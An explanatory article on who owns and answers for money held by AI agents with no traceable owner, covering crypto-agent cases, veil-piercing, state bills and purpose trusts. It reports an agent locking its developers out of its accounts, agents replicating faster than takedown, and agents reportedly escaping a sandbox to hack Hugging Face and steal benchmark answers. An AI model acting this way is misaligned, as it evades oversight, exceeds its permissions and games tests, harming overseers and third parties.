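# Who answers for money held by AI agents that have no clear owner

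## How an AI agent comes to hold money with no one behind it

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose actions and then carries them out. It can browse websites, write and run code, send messages and buy things. The simplest agents are scripts that repeatedly call the model and act on its reply. Since 2024, developers have given some agents money. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can trade, pay freelancers and rent the computers it runs on without a human signing any of the payments.

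The law usually deals with money and harm by finding a person who owns the funds or owes the debt, whom a court can order to pay or to stop. An *ownerless agent* is an AI agent whose acts and funds nobody can in practice trace to a person or organisation that a claimant could sue. Its owner may have died or gone into hiding, or may be an empty shell company. The funds remain, and the agent may go on trading for as long as it can pay for computing. Neither English nor United States law has a settled answer to who then owns the money, who compensates the people the agent harms, and who may switch it off. Several older rules might apply, though all of them were developed for property that did not act for itself. A court can look behind a company for the people who run it. A trustee can hold property for a purpose, the state can take what nobody owns, and a custodian may have to hand over a dormant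 account. A finder can claim a lost thing, and a claimant can sue a ship instead of its owner.

### Where the key is

How easily a creditor can find somebody depends largely on how the agent holds its funds. It is easiest when the money is in an account at a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. The company holds the money and owes it to a customer whose identity it has checked, while the agent has only a login, which the customer can revoke. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent trying to support itself would depend on services that take cryptocurrency, because agents have no legal identity of their own to show a bank.

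With self-custody, no company holds the money for the agent. A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, and the network accepts any transfer signed with that key, whoever made it. People can open wallets without registration or identification, and nobody can reverse a payment once the network has settled it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey, lists both features among those that matter for AI. A developer who gives an agent such a key can usually keep a copy. The agent and the developer then both control the wallet, and an outsider watching it cannot tell which of them moved the money.

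An agent can hold keys that its developer has no copy of if it runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an experiment with an agent named TEE_HEE, whose software generated the private key of an Ethereum wallet inside this environment and never sent it out. The developers started with access to the agent's account on the social network X, so the program logged in and replaced the password with one it generated inside the environment. It did the same for the linked email address, then deleted phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions so that the developers could not get back in through a password reset. The hardware then produced a signed certificate, called a remote attestation, containing a fingerprint of the exact software inside.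 Anyone could compare that fingerprint with the published code to check that no human held the passwords.

Even so, the builders kept some control over the agent. The program would reveal the account's credentials to its administrator seven days after launch, and the agent ran on a single machine that the builders could unplug. The post describes no such release for the wallet key, so unplugging the machine would have stopped the agent and presumably stranded any ether it held.

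### Control without title

In its post, Nous Research describes property as "defined by what one can independently defend". This fairly describes *control*, the practical power to move an asset, but not *title*, the legal right to it. People often have one without the other. A thief who copies a private key can move the asset but has no legal right to it. Title without control is also possible, as when an owner forgets the key or heirs inherit a wallet they cannot open.

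An AI agent can control money but not own it. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* says that agents cannot legally hold assets. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, states that under existing US law an agent cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong. The money must therefore belong to someone else or to no one. In the simple case, it belongs to the person who put it in. Ownership is less clear when the agent earned the money by trading, or when strangers sent it as a gift, which the agent cannot legally receive.

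The money held by an "ownerless" agent may therefore still have a legal owner. When a trader dies and leaves an agent running, the trader's heirs very probably own what is in the wallet, even if they have never heard of it. But no one is left who knows about the wallet, can open it, or will answer for what the agent does with it. An agent is ownerless when no one has practical control over it, and the competing frameworks disagree partly over whether its funds also lack a legal owner.

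### Feral, untethered, self-sovereign

Such agents go by several names, which describe different features. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call an agent *feral* when it has lost its principal, the person who funded it and set its objective. The term is borrowed from biology, where it describes domesticated animals that have gone wild. Their paper is speculative design built around an invented technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. Its scenarios are therefore arguments, not reports of events. Pearson prefers *untethered*, for an agent whose actions nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution in a way that a claimant could use. Qu and colleagues use *self-sovereign* for an agent that can support itself financially and keep running without human involvement.

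Qu and colleagues divide the way there into four levels. At level 1 a sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing, and can end the agent by withdrawing them. An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating costs,

E(R) ≥ C,

where C adds up model calls, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It still runs on one host or account, so whoever shuts that down can disable the agent however much money it has. At level 3 the agent sets up copies of itself on new machines faster than anyone takes them down. At level 4 it also revises its own strategies and code as conditions change.

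An agent can be ownerless without being self-sovereign, or self-sovereign and still have an owner. A crude trading script that runs on a prepaid server and whose owner died last week is feral and untethered at level 1, while a level 4 agent could have an owner with a published address. "Ownerless" comes closest to Pearson's "untethered", since both depend on whether a claimant can find somebody to sue. An agent's level matters because it determines how long the problem lasts. The dead trader's script stops when the server contract runs out, whereas an agent that covers its costs can run indefinitely. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on blockchain infrastructure only freezes when it cannot pay for its next transaction, and that anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later.

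### How the owner drops out

The most ordinary route is the owner's death. A person sets an agent trading, keeps the owner's keys, and then dies. Losing the keys leaves the agent in much the same position. The blockchain does not register either event, and the agent's wallet keeps working as before, but no one is left to notice or correct drift in the agent's behaviour. Hu and Fangting argue that market pressure then selects the agent's behaviour, so that over time it keeps doing whatever covers its costs, honest or not. The mechanism is credible, but there is still no documented case of a funded agent outliving its owner, and the paper describes immortal agents with no deployer as a future development.

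A group can also leave an agent with no one behind it. Some agents may belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members govern a pool of crypto assets by voting with tokens. If the members lose interest and stop voting, nobody is left who can instruct the agent, even though no one has died or resigned. This route, too, remains hypothetical for agents.

Owners also leave on purpose. Some may never have been findable, such as Pearson's example of a creator in North Korea, beyond the reach of ordinary legal process. Others renounce control in public, as TEE_HEE's builders did for a week. Pearson also points to OpenClaw, open-source agent software that anyone can run on a home machine with any model, and reckons that thousands of users have already given up control of such bots. Owners who give up the password may still be traceable. TEE_HEE's web page lists its creators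 by their online handles and names the organisations they worked for, which would give a claimant's lawyer plenty of leads.

Agents can also create other agents, as happened in at least one experiment, Spore.fun. The human behind the parent is easy to connect with the child but harder to connect with the great-grandchild, especially if somebody has meanwhile retrained the model or merged it with another. Much depends on how the wallets are set up, and Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for offspring. In the first, all the copies share one wallet, which the developer can drain. In the second, each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a second one shared with the developer. In the third, each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer has neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because developers profit from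 them. This would help claimants somewhat, since they could trace the payments to the developer.

Finally, the agent may have an owner only on paper. A shell company can formally own it and appear on a public register, yet leave a claimant with no true defendant and no money to recover. Pearson counts such an agent as untethered. Shell companies are common, but a company that exists only to front for an agent is so far hypothetical, as is the extreme case of one with no members. Hu and Fangting go further and imagine an agent that hires people through labour platforms to pass identity checks for it, sets up an empty DAO as its supposed governing body, and files flawless paperwork naming a human owner whom nobody has met.

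### The agents that have held real money

The best-documented agents with large sums to their names all had a person behind them. Truth Terminal, the earliest to become famous, was the work of Andy Ayrey, whom Helm describes in *It’s AI! It’s Crypto—It’s Crypto Meets AI!* as an artist and web designer living in rural New Zealand. The bot posted provocative messages on X, and in 2024 it received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. GOAT, a token inspired by its posts, then rose to a peak total valuation of $1 billion that December, according to Hu and Rong (2025) in *Spore in the Wild*.

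Accounts differ on how much of this the bot did itself. Hu and Rong write that it issued the GOAT token. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the developer, reports that crypto traders created GOAT and that the bot's allocation came to be worth over a million dollars. The interview's account is more likely, because Truth Terminal produced only text, and Ayrey chose among the possible continuations. Ayrey also held the money. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes a post in which Ayrey acknowledges managing the wallet and promises to transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". Anyone with a claim against Truth Terminal would therefore have known to contact Ayrey.

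Spore.fun came closer to having agents hold money with no one behind them. Marvin Tong and Phala Network, which rents out sealed computing, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a survival contest for agents. Each agent issued its own memecoin, a token whose price rests on popularity alone, and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If an agent pushed its token's valuation to $500,000, the software created a child with its own wallet and a mutated copy of the parent's settings. An agent that failed to reach that valuation within a set time, for example 14 days, had to destroy itself. Hu and Rong, who followed the experiment, counted two children in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

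The rules even covered money left by dead agents. Hu and Rong write that it went to a communal treasury, while *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes it as returning to the parent agent. In both accounts, software transferred the money without involving an heir, court or tax authority.

Spore.fun's founding rule was that only AI may create AI, but its developers intervened when automated traders began to buy up each new token at launch, and they kept a kill switch that could end any agent. X required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. Two of Spore.fun's core developers gave Hu and Rong hour-long interviews, so a claimant could have found them too. Hu and Rong raise, but do not answer, the harder question of whether the developers would owe anything for the conduct of a fourth-generation agent that no human had configured.

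The case of the agent Lobstar Wilde involved more money and an even more visible owner. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that on 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and sent 5 per cent of the supply to its wallet. That weekend a user on X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent the user all of its roughly 52 million tokens.

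In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the agent's mistake to a software crash. An overlong tool name had made the agent's conversation impossible to load, so Pash started a new one and told the agent to catch up from old transcripts. The agent recovered its habit of sending tokens to people who begged for money, but not the fact that its wallet already contained a large gift. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, then checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

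Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000 (ForkLog) to about $450,000 (Pash). The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. The recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). A large block of a thinly traded token seldom sells for its quoted price, and a creditor who seized an agent's wallet would face the same problem.

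Pash told the story in public, so it was clear whom to hold responsible, but less clear who owned the tokens. The donors meant them for Lobstar Wilde, which could not own them. The tokens may have become Pash's on arrival, or the donors may have kept some claim. The question has no practical importance here because Pash was there to assert a right or waive it. If nobody had been behind the wallet, the ownership of all 52 million tokens would have remained in doubt.

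No one knows how much money agents hold in total, or what share of it has no traceable owner. Published totals tend to come from companies with something to sell. BlockEden.xyz's *When AI Agents Own Assets* is an infrastructure vendor's post that repeats one agent platform's figures about its own business. Independent researchers are more reserved. Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. One agent in their survey earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance jobs in a 2025 benchmark. Models have become much better at long tasks since that benchmark appeared, so agents' inability to earn a living is becoming a weaker safeguard.

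### When the owner is obvious

Some of the most alarming conduct by AI agents raises no question of ownership. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working through a cybersecurity benchmark when they escaped their closed environment, found an internet connection and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. As Pearson observes, Hugging Face would have had an obvious defendant. OpenAI had made the agents and was using them, and it could afford to pay. The break-in was more serious than a mistaken gift of memecoins, but it is easier for the law to deal with.

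Pearson adds that the maker and user are not usually the same. Close to a billion people now use such systems. With an OpenClaw bot, one party may have trained the model, others may have written the agent software, and a private user may have switched it on with the same settings as everyone else. Even when all of them are identified, it can be unclear which of them should be held responsible, and a claimant dealing with an ownerless agent does not even reach that question.

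### Someone to pay, someone to watch, someone to stop it

OpenAI filled three roles in the Hugging Face incident that any framework for ownerless agents must fill by other means. One is *a person who pays*, meaning someone whom a court can order to compensate the victims and who has assets within the court's reach. Identifying a defendant is not enough, because the defendant may have too few reachable assets. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and the standard example is a shell company.

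An agent needs *a person who watches*, with a duty to follow what it does and enough information to notice when it goes wrong. Owners do this routinely, usually without a written agreement, so Hu and Fangting regard it as the loss that people don't notice. When an owner dies, the agent at first behaves as before, and problems may take months to appear.

There must also be *a person who may stop the agent*, which takes both legal authority and practical means. Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch, which gave them the means. A court handling a dead trader's estate might have the authority but not know which machine to turn off.

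An owner normally pays for an agent's losses and has the power to stop it, but different parties could hold these roles. For example, an insurer could pay for an agent's losses while only a cloud company that owes nothing for them could shut the agent down.

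## The view that a person can always be found: attribution and veil-piercing

The simplest answer is that every AI agent has an owner, because an agent is a software tool that somebody made and somebody switched on. On this view, the money in the agent's wallet belongs to one of those people, who must also compensate anyone the agent harms. Thad Claggett, an Ohio state representative who has tried to write this view into law, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", News From The States reports.

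### The agent as a tool

Ordinary law already provides much of what is needed to hold a person responsible for an AI agent's actions. The main obstacle is that many legal rules depend on what the defendant intended. A program has no intentions in the human sense, so people might escape liability by letting software do the harmful part. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or else measure its behaviour against what a reasonable person would have done. The people and companies that use the program would then answer for any shortfall.

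On this view, a person can be held responsible in three ways. Someone who uses an AI program is responsible for it much as an employer is for an employee. Someone who designs, trains or supervises it carelessly is liable for that carelessness. Someone who hosts a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. The host's duty could matter a good deal when an agent's creator has vanished, because the company renting out the server is usually easier to find.

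Contract law takes a similar approach. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be valid even if no human reviewed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that courts still have room to decide when an action is attributable. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that this kind of attribution achieves in practice what others hope to achieve by making AI systems legal persons.

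All of this depends on a court being able to attribute the conduct to somebody. Ayres and Balkin call human beings "always the real parties in interest", but their examples are defamation and copyright infringement by large language models, where the likely defendants are companies such as OpenAI. David Vladeck was more cautious in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He treated existing machines as instruments of the people and companies behind them, but acknowledged that fully autonomous machines might be quite different.

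California has put part of the tool view into statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. Another law firm, Baker Botts, rightly calls the prohibition narrow. It removes one defence without creating a new claim, so the claimant must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. If three strangers had each retrained an agent in turn, its original developer would still have plenty to argue. The statute also doesn't help a claimant who has no one to sue.

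### Ohio's definition of an owner

Claggett's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, goes much further. Its definition of "owner" covers any person or legally recognised entity that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. Most people would not call all of these owners. Under the bill, someone who wrote a trading agent would be an owner, and so would a customer who ran a copy of it, even if neither had ever had a right to the money in its wallet.

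Section 1357.05 of the bill covers that money. It bars AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets. All assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" a system go to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. Under this rule, the tokens that strangers sent to the wallet of the agent Lobstar Wilde would have belonged to Nik Pash, who had set up and run the agent.

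The rule works less well when different people developed, deployed and operated the agent, as with an OpenClaw bot, because the bill sets no order of priority among them. The phrase "otherwise associated with" is also very broad. If an agent stole a stranger's cryptocurrency, a literal reading would attribute it to the agent's developer. A court would presumably hold that the victim still owned it, but would have to rely on ordinary property law to do so.

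Section 1357.06 of the bill makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm it causes, while developers and manufacturers are liable for defects that cause harm. Owners must also maintain oversight of any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. The agent can never be liable, and the bill makes any attempt to hold it liable void, which would rule out a claim against the fund in the agent's own name.

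Section 1357.11 is about companies. Ordinarily a company's debts are its own, and a court makes the people behind it pay only in special cases. Lawyers call this veil-piercing. Under the bill, a claimant who wants to pierce the veil for a breach of its provisions must prove one of three things:

- somebody intentionally gave an AI-related subsidiary or shell company too little capital, in order to evade paying damages;
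- somebody used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI;
- a parent company, controlling entity or key stakeholder directly controlled the AI's development, deployment or risk decisions while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The section is worded to protect parent companies and stakeholders, though it appears to help claimants. They have no liability under the doctrine unless the claimant proves one of the three grounds, and the official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) reads it the same way. Each ground also involves a person who meant to evade, obscure or shield. If an agent's sole owner set up a properly funded company and then died, and the agent gradually lost the money, it is hard to see which ground a later victim could prove.

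### What the states have passed

*House Bill No. 1769*, introduced in the Missouri House of Representatives, closely matches Ohio's text in its definition of "owner", its attribution of assets and its three grounds for piercing the veil. The main difference is that Ohio's version begins by denying liability, while Missouri's gives courts a power, providing that they "may pierce" the veil on any of the three grounds if an AI system has caused significant harm.

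The committee version of the bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, dropped the piercing clause and replaced "owner" with "deployer". It also exempted people who release software free under an approved open-source licence from the definition of "developer". That would seem to protect people who write free agent software such as OpenClaw, but "deployer" still included anyone who "creates" an AI system, so they could have counted as deployers instead.

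The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* took the opposite approach. It kept the piercing grounds, added a separate category of "operator", and barred defendants from blaming an agent's autonomous or emergent behaviour alone. It defined a "stakeholder" as anyone with a vested interest in the system. Read broadly, that could include people who merely held an agent's token, but the piercing clause applied only to "key" stakeholders.

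None of these bills became law. The Senate passed a version of its bill on 6 May 2026, but a House committee rejected it unanimously six days later. Opponents quoted by the Columbia Missourian complained of overreach and drafting errors. The House bills died when the session ended, according to the legal tracker Ungovr. In Ohio, the House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported on 9 November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation.

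At least four states had passed laws against AI personhood by December 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and Tennessee joined them in April 2026. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill 94 to 2, but it went no further. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

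The enacted laws do much less than the failed bills would have. Idaho's law is one short section that bars artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from receiving personhood. According to FastDemocracy's *Statutes and Codification*, Tennessee's law clarifies that the word "person" in the state code does not include AI, software or machines. Both laws prevent an agent from owning its wallet, but neither specifies who does own it. Idaho's law also does not change companies' legal personality, so a company can still hold an agent's money.

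### Looking behind the company

A company is a legal person separate from its owners. It can own a wallet, and if the agent using that wallet runs up debts, the company owes them. Suppose a trader forms a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American company, and puts an agent's wallet in its name. The agent cheats a customer out of $200,000, but the wallet holds only $5,000. The customer can win a judgment against the LLC fairly easily. To reach the trader's house and savings, the customer has to persuade a court to disregard the company.

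Most US states use some version of the *alter ego* test, and California's has two parts. The customer must first show such a unity of interest and ownership that the company and the trader no longer have separate personalities. Typical evidence is that the trader paid personal bills with the company's money, kept no records, never put in enough capital, or took money out of the company when it got into trouble. The customer must then show that treating the debt as the company's alone would be unjust. An unpaid judgment is not enough to prove this. If the customer proves both parts, the court makes the trader liable for the whole debt.

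An agent's wallet could provide good evidence for the first part. If a trader kept a copy of the private key and regularly moved profits into a personal wallet, the blockchain would hold a public record of the transfers. But if the agent generated its own key inside a trusted execution environment, as TEE_HEE did, and the trader took no money, that evidence would not exist. The test therefore works better against people who used an agent as a front than against those who gave up control of it.

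English courts are much more reluctant. The leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited* (2013), arose from a divorce. A lower court had awarded the wife £17.5 million, but the houses she wanted as part-payment belonged to companies that the husband owned and controlled. Lord Sumption divided the earlier cases into two kinds. In some, a company merely conceals the facts, and a court that looks behind it to see who is really involved is not piercing the veil. In the others, a person deliberately evades an existing legal obligation by putting a company in the way. Only the second kind, *evasion*, allows a court to disregard the company. The law firm Ogier notes that three of the other six judges expressly agreed with this analysis.

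Yasmin Prest won the houses without the court piercing the corporate veil. The court inferred that the companies held the houses on trust for her husband, who had been the real owner of the houses all along. Soon afterwards, the Solicitors Journal (2013) advised lawyers that trying to pierce the veil would almost always fail, and that they should exhaust other arguments first.

The requirement that the obligation already exist is a problem for victims of an agent. If the trader sets up the company in January and the agent cheats somebody in June, the trader had no obligation to evade in January, and the debt was the company's from the start. English law would help if the trader moved the wallet into a company after losing a lawsuit. The trust argument may be more useful. If the trader put up the money and the company only holds it, a court may find that the trader still owns it, and the trader's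 creditors can then claim it.

A claimant may also face the reverse problem, where the trader personally owes the debt but has put everything into the LLC. *Reverse piercing* makes the company's assets available for the owner's debts. American courts disagree about it. A California appeal court refused it against a corporation in 2008, and another allowed it against an LLC in 2017. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted it in 2021, but only for exceptional cases. Judges worry that it could harm innocent co-owners and the company's own creditors, who relied on its assets. An agent's company may have no co-owners, but the agent's other victims would also be creditors of the company.

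### How often piercing succeeds

American claimants who ask a court to pierce the veil often win. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991), the first large study, examined about 1,600 reported cases and found that courts had pierced in about 40 per cent. *Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) covered 2,908 cases up to 2006 and found a rate of 48.51 per cent. A third study, by John Matheson, found 31.86 per cent for cases between 1990 and April 2008, according to a survey of the research in FBT Gibbons' *Alter ego piercing the mists of metaphor*. The studies cover different periods and selected cases differently, so their different rates don't show that courts became more or less willing to pierce. *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2026) pooled the later data and found lower rates than Thompson's but no significant downward trend.

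Thompson found that courts pierced the veil more often in contract cases (about 42 per cent) than in tort cases (about 31 per cent), where the claimant usually had no prior dealings with the company. Oh found that tort claims did better, which is more intuitive because somebody who signs a contract with a thinly funded company at least had the chance to check its finances. The disagreement matters for AI agents because many people harmed by an agent will never have chosen to deal with it, and their claims have better prospects if Oh is right. Oh also found that individual shareholders were at greater risk than corporate groups, which should help claimants against a lone trader.

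In Oh's data, the most successful claims were those involving fraud or misrepresentation. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, concluded that in around three-quarters of the cases studied, a court could rationally have found either that the owners had deceived creditors or that they had siphoned off the company's assets. An owner who lost interest in an agent, or died, has not deceived creditors or siphoned off assets by doing so.

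Oh and Dignam's *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* collected only 213 British veil-piercing cases from 1885 to 2014 and found a low success rate that had recently been falling.

These figures do not give the odds for the victim of an ownerless agent. Lawyers rarely spend money on a piercing claim unless they have found somebody worth suing, and many strong claims settle before a judge rules. Boyd and Hoffman, who studied these selection effects, concluded that shareholders can do very little to protect themselves from piercing "apart from being very big". The datasets also exclude claims that were never brought because there was nobody to name.

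### Companies with no one in them

A company might also be set up so that there is no one behind the veil. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described how to do this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. A person forms an LLC as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, transfers the program's funds to the company and then resigns. The LLC then has no members. The program that makes its decisions is not a legal person, but it hardly needs to be, because the LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue.

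Whether this works depends on how long an LLC may go without members. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. In Delaware, the last member's personal representative has 90 days to agree to continue the company, "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern reads such limits as default rules that a founder can override in the operating agreement. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, answer that legislatures allowed a gap in membership so that someone could fill it, and that no court would read it as permission for a company to have no members indefinitely. No court seems to have decided the question.

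The critics have the better reading of the statutes, and I think most judges would agree, but this would not help claimants much. A dissolved LLC continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs, and here nobody is left to do that unless a claimant or an official asks a court to appoint someone. Meanwhile, the agent still has the key that controls the money. Bayern has also proposed a variant that avoids the time limit, in which two LLCs become each other's only member and the human founder then leaves both.

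Lynn LoPucki took the idea as a warning. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), named for legal entities with no human controller, argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, with or without Bayern's device. Governments, particularly in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they register. If one state tightened its rules, a company could move to another that wanted the registration fees. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime, because having no human to punish is most useful there. English law requires every company to have at least one human director, but a nominee who only signs the forms would meet the requirement.

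Ohio's bill would forbid appointing an AI system as a manager or director. Bayern's plan may not need an appointment, because the operating agreement binds the company to the program's output. A court might still hold the founder responsible for setting up the arrangement, but only if the founder could be found.

### Courts and leaderless groups

Many blockchain projects never formed a company, so there is no veil to pierce. American courts have instead treated the participants as an association or partnership. These cases come closest to testing the tool view against the claim that the software runs itself.

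In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO, which ran a platform for leveraged crypto trading. The company bZeroX had built the platform and handed control to the DAO's token holders in 2021. The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the lawsuit through the website's help chat box and posted a notice in the online forum. Industry groups objected that this was not proper service on anyone. Judge William Orrick had the CFTC also serve bZeroX's two founders, since they were identifiable token holders, and then ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued and had received notice.

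No one came to court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and a permanent trading ban. It also ordered the DAO and any company providing web hosting or domain names to take the website down. Such an order can work without the defendant's cooperation because hosting companies have addresses and obey courts, but it could not remove the underlying programs from the blockchain.

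The founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, and their company had jointly settled with the CFTC for $250,000. The regulator treated the founders as personally liable for the DAO's violations because they had voted their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that nothing in the statute made voting the test of liability. Such a test also gives token holders a reason to stop voting, which would leave a DAO's agents with even less supervision.

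Private claimants have had some success with partnership law. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners whether or not they meant to be, and each is liable for all the partnership's debts. In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO*, users of the same platform sued after a hacker tricked a developer and stole about $55 million, including about $1.7 million of theirs. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego let the case go ahead on the theory that the holders of governance tokens were partners. In *Samuels v Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's token sued the DAO and four investment firms. In November 2024 the judge rejected the argument that Lido was only software and let the claims proceed against three of the firms, which had allegedly taken part in running it. The judge dismissed the fourth firm because the complaint described it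 as little more than an investor.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so neither made anyone pay. Still, they would help someone harmed by a DAO's agent, who could claim the full loss from one wealthy token holder. A member who voted once and then lost interest might still be a partner, though that too is undecided. The rulings don't help when a group of AI agents runs a business together, because a partnership needs at least two persons and the group contains none.

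### Walking away

An owner who expects trouble might give up the agent. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it when they could renounce ownership and still use its services, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) takes this question as a starting point. Renunciation may end the owner's title to the agent and its money, but it does not necessarily end the owner's liability.

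Releasing the agent is an act of the owner, and if it was careless, the owner is liable for the foreseeable results, just as someone who leaves a car running on a hill would be. California's statute uses the past tense, applying to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so even a former user cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense. Ohio's definition is in the present tense, so a founder who had given up every password could dispute whether someone who created an agent years ago still "creates" it.

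English law already addresses this problem for animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, a person who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper, so whoever abandons a dangerous dog stays liable for its bites. The same rule would fit the feral agent rather well and close the gap that Cowen describes, but no legislature has passed one for AI agents.

Such a rule would still be harsh on somebody who releases free agent software, because that person cannot supervise thousands of copies but would have to answer for all of them for life. Any claim based on carelessness also weakens over time. If the agent has earned its own money for six years, rewritten its trading strategy and received top-ups from strangers, the original owner can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others caused it, and even California's statute leaves both arguments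 open. Perversely, the rule would also make it easy to sue TEE_HEE's builders, who gave up control in public, but hard to sue a person who avoided liability by saying nothing and using a new wallet.

### A description without a name

Attribution rules identify the person who should answer for an agent by role, such as "developer", "deployer" or "owner", and a claimant still has to find out who that person is. If the person has simply stayed anonymous, a subpoena to an exchange or a hosting company may be enough to identify them. It will not be enough if the creator paid in cryptocurrency from a wallet with no history, or lives beyond the reach of any court order. If the person has died, the claim is against the estate, and an executor who did not know about the agent may have distributed the inheritance years before the agent did any harm.

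Veil-piercing requires more, because the claimant needs both a company and someone who controls it. If a dead trader's script is still running on a prepaid server, there is no company. Bayern's LLC is a company, but nobody controls it once the founder has gone. Even the broad grounds for veil-piercing in the Ohio and Missouri bills would not help the claimant in either case.

If a statute like Ohio's attributes an agent's wallet to the person responsible for it, the wallet has a legal owner even when nobody knows who that is. A finder or a state that wanted the money could no longer claim that it belonged to no one, and would have to overcome the title of an owner who might never appear.

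## The view that a trustee should hold the funds: purpose trusts

Attribution rules assign responsibility only after an agent has caused harm. With a trust, the owner can choose the responsible person in advance and give them the money to look after. Andy Ayrey had something like this in mind when promising to transfer the wallet of the bot Truth Terminal to a trust or similar entity.

In a trust, the *settlor* provides the property, the *trustee* holds legal title to it and manages it, and the *beneficiary* benefits from it. Suppose a grandmother transfers £100,000 to a solicitor on trust to pay for her grandson's schooling. The solicitor legally owns the money but must use it for the schooling, and the grandson can go to court to enforce that duty. Unlike a company, a trust is not a legal person, so the trustee signs its contracts, opens its bank accounts and answers any lawsuit about it.

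An AI agent cannot fill any of these roles, because it cannot own property or sue a trustee who neglects it. A trust for an agent would usually have to be a *purpose trust*, which serves a stated purpose, such as running the agent, rather than a person. English law normally treats such trusts as void.

### Why English courts want a beneficiary

The rule goes back to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a case about a will that left a fortune to the bishop for whatever benevolent purposes he thought best. The court refused to uphold the trust because the purposes were too wide to be charitable, and a non-charitable trust needs "somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". Lawyers call this requirement the *beneficiary principle*.

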